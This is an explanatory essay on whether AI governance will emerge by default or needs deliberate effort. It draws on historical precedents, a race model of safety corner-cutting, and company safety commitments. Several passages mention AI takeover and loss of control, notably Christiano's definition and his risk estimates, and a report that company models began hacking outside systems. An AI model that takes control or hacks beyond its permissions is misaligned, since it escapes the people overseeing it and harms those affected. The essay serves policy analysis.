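# Will AI governance emerge by default, or does it need deliberate intervention?

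## What the question asks and where it came from

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company rules, agreements and institutions that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how this governance will come about. Some expect governments, companies and universities to deal with those dangers as part of their normal work, much as they did with aircraft and medicines. Others think these institutions will do too little, or act too late, unless somebody deliberately pushes them to act.

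Governance here includes more than law. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, also counts voluntary standards, industry norms and the habits of individual companies and design teams. This matters because some of the claims that AI will be governed without deliberate intervention are about firms and professions, and have little to do with parliaments.

AI governance emerges by default when existing institutions produce it by following their ordinary incentives and duties. For example, an insurer might decline to cover a product whose risks it cannot price, or a legislature might respond to a widely reported accident. Deliberate intervention is organised effort to establish governance of advanced AI risks through research, drafting policy, advocacy, funding or placing experts in government.

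Most real cases fall somewhere between these two extremes. A senator who reads about a dangerous AI model and asks for a bill is doing a legislator's usual job, but the reporter may have got the story from a non-profit that exists to test dangerous models, and the aide who drafts the bill may hold a fellowship funded by a worried donor. An argument of this kind began in November 2023, when *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, attributed President Biden's executive order on AI and the first international AI safety summit, in Britain, mainly to the striking progress of language models. Some commenters objected that none of this "just happened" and that AI safety campaigners had put in a huge amount of work. Another commenter thought both explanations were partly right. China had regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI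 although worry about human extinction had little influence there, which looked like governance by default, while key parts of Biden's order looked like the campaigners' doing.

### Three tests

"Will AI be governed?" is too loose a question to answer, so it helps to split it into three: whether governance exists at all, whether it is adequate to the risk, and whether it arrives in time.

Whether AI regulation will exist and whether it will be adequate are separate questions. Barnett thought substantial regulation would come whatever campaigners did, but he worried about its quality. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties and which arguably missed its target. The act made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself infringed no copyright, and some critics blame it for discouraging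 research on cryptography.

Whether regulation comes in time depends on its lead time, the gap between the decision to regulate and the day the rule takes effect. If a danger is two years away and the lead time is three years, even a well-designed rule will come a year too late.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means one system can translate a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job each. Developers build such a model by training a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules, on large amounts of text and other data. They find out much of what it can do by testing it afterwards, which makes it difficult for lawmakers to know what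 they are regulating. According to Schiff, the boom in generative AI in late 2022 largely blindsided European officials who had already spent years on AI policy, and brought the idea of a "frontier model" into policy debate.

Frontier AI also keeps advancing. In 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. According to the campaigner Andrea Miotti in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), it could find and exploit serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

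Catastrophic risk here means a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths, or of people losing control of AI systems. Misuse is one route to it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, puts misuse by bad actors first among AI's harms in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are on the calmer side of the debate, accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that AI-assisted hacking puts hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. They are less alarmed about biological weapons because, although AI may make the information easier to get, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

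Loss of control is the stranger idea. In a lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", so that a person who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford included the related danger that human rulers might use AI to build unusually repressive and long-lived dictatorships.

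### Muehlhauser's question

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI. He asked, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), whether one could trust the world's top decision-makers with human-level AI, or whether it would take the special efforts that writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky were calling for. He then set out an "argument for hope". He did not accept it himself, and he credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details either. It has three premises:

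1. If visible signals come before advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will come before it.
3. If elites take safety measures, they will manage the arrival of AI just fine.

Muehlhauser supported the first premise by pointing out that governments had already acted on the risk of asteroid impacts and were spending heavily on climate change. He argued that selfishness should help too, because a politician may expect to escape the worst of a warmer climate but not a disaster that kills everyone. He added that information about risks was getting easier to find.

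The second premise rests on how AI research usually progresses. New ideas often need years of tinkering before they work, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly risen smoothly. As general AI approached, tests of "human-level performance" at one task after another would come more and more often, and people would notice. Researchers would probably also understand why a successful system worked.

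The support for the third premise is more varied. Leaders can find good experts with crude rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build may be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust. Early AI systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones, and it may be possible to overcome arms races between developers.

Muehlhauser noted that the argument as stated is not deductively valid. It works better as a chain of probabilities. The chance that events follow the hopeful path is

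P(signals) × P(measures, given signals) × P(measures suffice, given both).

Three premises that are each fairly likely can together be only about as likely as not. If each had a probability of 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 0.51. The chance of a good outcome would be at least that high, since things might also turn out well by luck or because the problem proves easy.

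He objected to each premise. He argued that elites often fail to act effectively even with plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, and he thought any measures elites did take would probably be insufficient.

Of the three premises, events have tested the second most directly, and it has held up well. Barnett contrasted the attention AI received in 2023 with Yudkowsky's 2011 picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team makes a sudden discovery while the world is paying no attention. AI has instead advanced in public, inside large companies. Lawfare (2026), a US site on law and security, even called Mythos a "warning shot". But evidence of growing ability does not always prompt people to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) argues that we should expect a response only if an event is timely, visceral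 and sudden, because people can fail to notice a danger that builds gradually.

Now that there are signals, the first premise can also be tested by looking at what institutions did after seeing them. The third is much harder to test. Small failures give some indication of whether the measures work, but only the arrival of very powerful AI would settle it, and if the measures fell short, there might be no second attempt. The argument also doesn't explicitly account for time. It considers only whether a signal comes, but it matters a great deal whether the signal comes ten years ahead or six months.

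A few weeks later, in *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser gave his own answer, "probably not", and collected other people's opinions, which he described as unrepresentative. Christiano, then among the optimists, argued that each hard problem of controlling AI would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, and that a company with a badly controlled system has a strong commercial reason to fix it. Anna Salamon of MIRI added that nobody profits if AI escapes human control and kills everyone.

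The economist James Miller replied in effect that this is not enough. Suppose the United States and China can each develop superhuman AI slowly and safely or quickly and dangerously. If China goes slowly, the United States can gain a decisive lead by hurrying. If China hurries, the United States would rather hurry too than lose. Both may end up racing although both would prefer that neither did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Robin Hanson, another economist, thought Miller's assumptions "quite extreme" but did not say why. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined steady progress and a "last-minute scramble" by elites to slow AI down, which would probably come too late to matter.

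### The MIRI case study

To get beyond opinions, MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to look at how policy-makers had handled comparable problems. The findings appeared in MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sinick was also helping with a sister project, Muehlhauser and Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), on how to act on AI while knowing so little about it.

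Sinick and Muehlhauser first agreed on six features that would make a historical case a useful guide. Here is how they rated two of the cases.

| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| The threat comes at a somewhat unpredictable time | Yes, though financial crises recur | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has little experience with it | Partly: new in degree, not in kind | Partly: some nations had already eliminated it at home |
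| A good outcome needs difficult global coordination | Difficult, but mostly national | Yes, but of a different sort |
| Preparation takes careful work in advance | Not established | Yes, but mostly complete before the campaign began |
| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Weak to moderate; some key figures earned large bonuses | National savings: the US spent about $100 million on routine vaccination in 1968 |
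| The stakes are global | Smaller than AGI, but the closest of the main cases | Yes, about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

Sinick called the decisions behind the 2008 financial crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI well. The crisis hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. They also seemed to fail in familiar ways. Senior officials dismissed warnings from Brooksley Born, a US financial regulator, about excessive borrowing, which suggested overconfidence and neglect of unlikely but severe outcomes. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each could assume that someone else was handling them.

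Slow action on climate change, the comparison most people would make, is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a threat to their own lives. The worst effects of climate change fall on poor people in poor countries, so leaders have much less personal reason to act than they would against AI that threatened everyone. The expected damage also seemed far smaller, with the world's poorest losing about a fifth of their yearly income in the median case and a very low risk of human extinction.

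Self-preservation motivates only people who believe in the danger, a weakness in this reasoning that Sinick partly identified. He observed that someone who thinks AI risk is small may agree that it needs attention and still leave the work to others. A politician who thinks this way will treat AI much as politicians have treated the climate, which makes the case that MIRI set aside relevant again.

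The remaining cases were less informative. Solar storms can damage satellites and power grids, but even the highest cost estimate Sinick found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over fifty years. The 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. He thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would count against elites even if the chance of all-out nuclear war had been only 1%, because leaders made many poor decisions while their own lives were at stake. MIRI labelled this a guess. Experts on cyberwarfare disagreed too much for a quick reading to settle anything, and the treaty that protected the ozone layer looked like a possible success that deserved more study.

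This evidence is thin, as MIRI acknowledged. It published after studying a handful of cases to get feedback, and said it could not draw confident conclusions on the main question. The account of 2008 rests on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder. Muehlhauser later gathered more material from audiobooks on nuclear weapons, intelligence agencies and finance, but said he was only collecting it. The six criteria are more durable, because anyone who applies them to a precedent has to say how it resembles AI.

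### How historical cases mislead

More cases would not have solved the deeper problem that nobody has a fair sample of the past. People remember the cases that fit their view of elites, such as the Iraq War and the 2008 crash if they think elites fail, or the eradication of smallpox if they think elites cope. The remedy would be to collect past warnings at random and see how each turned out, but a commenter on Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) pointed out that this is hard.

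Hindsight distorts the cases that do get chosen. Born's warnings stand out now because the crash followed, but at the time officials heard them alongside other predictions of trouble. Hindsight can also make decision-makers look better than they were. Sinick himself, in an opinion Muehlhauser collected, was optimistic partly because countries had used only two nuclear weapons in war despite owning more than ten thousand. Yet his case study counted the close call over Cuba as evidence against the same elites. Decades without a nuclear war could reflect either careful leadership or luck.

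Before the year 2000, programmers repaired large amounts of software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, which made it easy to believe that there had never been a problem. The philosopher Stefan Schubert used the episode as an example of "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He argued that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and that forecasts of doom often serve as warnings, so they turn out wrong when people heed them and avert the disaster.

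Schubert listed conditions under which people do sleepwalk into catastrophe: it comes too fast, it is hard to observe, it never becomes vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns, rivalry or free-riding blocks cooperation, or the problem is technically harder than it first appeared. A pessimist about AI would say that most of these apply. The software repairs show that people acted, but not whether they would have acted if nobody had spent years sounding the alarm, which is what one needs to know when deciding between default and deliberate governance. Barnett saw little value in even forecasting that counterfactual for AI, since campaigners would almost certainly intervene.

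### The two positions today

Barnett's essay remains one of the clearest arguments that regulation will come by default. He argued that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI improves noticeably over years, which gives society time to study the risks, and that people naturally care about not being killed. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are optimistic for different reasons. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policy. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. But they do not think the transition will be smooth "by default".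 They trust normal policymaking to manage it, provided that somebody does the work. In their 2026 essay they concede that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can use AI without waiting for an organisation to change. Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they describe the US government's record on it so far as underwhelming.

At the other end is MIRI, which has since turned from technical research towards policy and public communication. In its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes nothing less will stop smarter-than-human AI from destroying humanity. If that is right, ordinary regulation will be inadequate however early it comes. Christiano, who was optimistic in 2013 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation,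 worries more about time. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He put the chance of an actual takeover in that period at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. He had earlier hoped that each problem of control would follow an easier one, but that only helps if there is time to solve the easier one first.

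## What companies do on their own: incentives and voluntary commitments

Christiano was optimistic in 2013 partly because a company whose AI system misbehaves has a strong commercial motive to fix it. If that motive covered every kind of danger, companies would govern AI by themselves and nobody would need to campaign for it. Which dangers the motive covers depends on who bears the harm when something goes wrong.

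### Why companies pay for safety

The most obvious reason for companies to make their products safer is to win customers. In the 1950s only one American in five was willing to fly, and airliners had 14 or 15 major accidents a year. Boeing could not expand its commercial business while people were afraid to fly, so it worked closely with the federal aviation regulator to make flying safer. Between 1955 and 1991 the number of flights grew at least tenfold, yet accidents fell to four or five a year. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill used this history to argue that even inherently risky industries can become much safer when the public will not tolerate accidents.

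The heads of AI companies talk in similar terms. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said at the White House in September 2026 that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

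A company's reputation also depends on its rivals, because the public often can't tell one firm from another. Careful firms therefore have a reason to press careless ones to improve, and an industry may adopt a code of conduct to win back trust or keep regulators away. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

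Skilled engineers can also influence companies by leaving or speaking out, as employees of several AI companies did in an open letter in July 2026. But managers can ignore them. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Where the motive runs out

These pressures encourage a company to prevent only the losses it would bear itself. Much of the harm from a catastrophic misuse of AI would be an externality, meaning it would fall on people other than those whose decisions caused it.

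Take an invented example. A developer could spend $50 million on making its most dangerous model harder to steal, and this would cut the expected loss to society by $400 million. Society would come out $350 million ahead. The developer, however, bears only 1% of the loss, through lawsuits, departing customers and a lower share price. Its own saving is

0.01 × $400 million = $4 million,

so it would be paying $50 million to save $4 million, and it declines. The measure would start to pay for itself only if the developer's share of the loss rose above 50/400, or 12.5%.

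The developer in the example calculates correctly but doesn't count the harm to most of the people who would get hurt. Nobody involved is malicious or confused about the risk.

The share of the loss that falls on the company varies widely by harm. If a chatbot gives paying customers wrong answers, the company may bear most of the loss, so it will work hard on accuracy. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack a hospital, the company may bear very little. We should therefore expect the same company to guard carefully against some risks and spend little on others. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, which limits its share of the loss from the very largest harms.

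Investors do not necessarily correct this, because they bear a share of the company's losses but not of the losses to other people. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

### The race model

A natural reply, which Anna Salamon gave in 2013, is that nobody profits from a catastrophe that kills everyone. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which competitors skimp on safety even though they all regard disaster as the worst possible outcome.

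In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

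A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins even if it is careful, but when μ is small, a mediocre team can overtake the others by dropping its precautions.

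Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them choose the same *s*. Now one team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because it turns a rival's success into its own whenever the AI works. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The temptation disappears when gain and cost balance, at

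*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability and in which they know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
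|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make things worse here because each has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions and just as much to gain. Less hostility between teams helps a great deal.

More surprisingly, teams that know about capabilities can be less careful than teams that know nothing, because they can react to a close rival. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes as much care as its lead allows without tempting the runner-up to overtake it by being reckless. If its lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1, its safety is 0.3, and the world faces a 70% chance of disaster.

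Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When μ and *e* are both low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own. The risk is never higher when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, than in either of those cases.

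The bottom row of the table is closest to the situation of frontier AI companies, which publish test results for their systems and watch each other's releases. The harmful information in the model is about capability, so the table is not an argument for secrecy about safety. A company can disclose how it guards its systems without showing how close it is to a breakthrough.

The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the race has one finish line and one winner. Real companies release a new model every few months, and several of them make money at once. An early failure can hurt a company in that position, so it has a reason to avoid one. The assumption of a single finish line would be more realistic if one company's AI could improve itself so quickly that nobody else caught up.

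Another assumption of the model is that every precaution slows development. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that a system may need some safety to work at all, so developers will provide that much out of self-interest. The objection is right about ordinary reliability, which customers can see. It is weaker for protection against theft or misuse, because a product can lack that protection and still sell well.

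Another assumption is that all the teams agree about the danger. In practice they don't, and a team that wrongly thinks precautions are unnecessary is more likely to skip them and finish first. That would make the real situation worse than the modelled one.

The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Leaving one out is a defect in a forecast, but it makes the model useful for studying what companies would do alone. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for the AI industry, so the model can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not how large the risk is. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them, agreeing to leave the equilibrium together and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. A single company could do at most the last of these alone.

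### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

Other industries have tried to escape this kind of trap by agreeing on common standards. One of the best-studied attempts is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association adopted in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

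Responsible Care was a condition of membership in the association. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, but it set no targets for results. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any members by the time of the study described below.

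King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used the reports that American factories must file with the government on their releases of toxic chemicals, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the pollution expected from a factory of a given size and industry, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that estimate.

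Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which fits the idea that companies join to protect a shared reputation. After joining, they cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

That last result is uncertain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time to control for unmeasured differences between firms. But this method can estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The data give no sign that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, but they are not enough to establish that it slowed them down.

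The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, members kept improving at roughly their old pace, while non-members improved faster than before, possibly because the programme drew public attention to them.

King and Lenox attribute the poor result to opportunism. Bad performers have the most to gain from a respectable label (adverse selection), and once they have it they can relax, because nobody checks (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, since every company benefits when the industry's public image improves, whether or not it helped. The chemical companies put their image ahead of clean air, and a company can improve its image without polluting less.

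In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that the industry resisted the findings at first but then introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining companies that fell short. Later research suggested that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. So a voluntary programme can improve, although in this case it took more than a decade and an unflattering study by outsiders. That study was possible only because a law forced factories to publish their emissions.

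### Why the nuclear operators did better

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the operators had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required them to.

INPO's methods were far more intrusive than those of Responsible Care. The National Commission described them as they stood around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Every two years, about 20 people spent five to six weeks inspecting each site. Some were INPO's permanent staff, and others were on loan from rivals of the utility being inspected. They graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. The head of a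 utility with a 4 had to explain it to the group. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The operators faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurance company considered the grades when it set premiums, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney attributes this to American liability law, which in effect made the operators insure each other. Because each one stood to pay for the others' accidents, the industry bore a cost that might otherwise have been an externality.

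This system had government power behind it, because INPO reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors found pervasive safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

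Afterwards the industry had fewer emergency shutdowns and much lower rates of radiation accidents. The National Commission credits INPO with part of the improvement, though nobody can compare these reactors with similar ones without INPO, and the NRC regulated them throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

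King and Lenox point to another advantage the nuclear industry had. There were few operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility could spend more on safety without losing customers to a cheaper rival. Chemical companies didn't have this protection, and AI companies don't have it either.

Purely voluntary schemes have also failed more dramatically. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". American power companies persuaded the government to let them manage coal ash under their own plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but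 not replace it.

Its report gives a more favorable account of Responsible Care than King's, crediting pressure from executives of leading firms more than formal penalties. The two views are fairly close. Peer pressure worked at INPO because every chief executive saw the same grades from the same inspectors, while chemical executives in the 1990s had only each other's self-assessments.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

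In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which are public promises that no law enforces. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), sharing information about risks and labeling AI-generated content. The companies also promised to protect their models' weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because anyone who steals the weights has the model.

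In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions using the original wording, and looked for public evidence from the companies themselves. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

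The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Scores on individual promises say more about incentives than the totals do:

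| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which it is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed dangers | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company describes what its model can do, which is also how one advertises a model. Far fewer show evidence of the costly work that mainly protects other people. Protection of model weights did worst of all the commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on it and none got full marks. (Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds, it can't be above 21%, so 17% must be the right figure.)

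Labelling AI-generated images and audio is one exception to this pattern. Companies that generate them scored 84% on average, although the benefit goes largely to the public. Many of these companies follow an existing industry standard, which makes labelling cheaper and puts rivals on the same footing.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Most of the promises were to act, not to publish what was done, and publishing security details can help thieves. Some promises also made little sense for companies that mostly use other firms' models. The wording was sometimes so loose that the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step.

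High scores are just as hard to interpret, because they don't show whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the second group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments. Checking this would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed, which nobody required the companies to disclose. Among other remedies, Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, listing what they did to keep it.

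### Safety frameworks and Anthropic's pause

In September 2023 Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out dangerous abilities that a future model might have, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would stop developing and releasing more capable models until it could. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

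Under the policy, Anthropic turned on stricter protections in May 2025, including software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the previous version had led it to build these protections sooner, at a reasonable cost to the company. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, now also include the idea that developers should publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

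On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the decision to a collective action problem. If one developer stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

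The reasoning, here from one of the competitors, is close to the race model's. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

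Another reason was that Anthropic's thresholds had not given the clear warnings that it had expected to persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. Some of the safeguards for later stages also looked beyond what a private company could do. The research organisation RAND had concluded that defending model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

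The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

Under the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger protections against theft by governments are now only a recommendation to the industry. In return, the company promises a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. It keeps its existing protections and will try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better and cost about the same.

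Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and its old promise to do so had an escape clause. The first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that the company would abandon under pressure, but they feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without copying the new reports.

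The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

Both reactions fit the same conclusion about default governance. The policy produced safeguards when they were manageable, and Anthropic withdrew the part that might one day have made it fall behind its competitors. Anthropic was entitled to make that change on its own, and it issued three further versions in April and May. The company also addressed the default view directly, writing that getting governments to act on AI safety was a long-term project and "not something that is happening organically" as AI becomes more capable.

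### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a run of security incidents involving AI models, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, are not on the list.

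The signatories agreed that a company building frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

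The Accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures could become law later. The companies that signed already had several of the practices in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so even perfect compliance would not show that the Accord had changed much.

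It originally had no dates either. In December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
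| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

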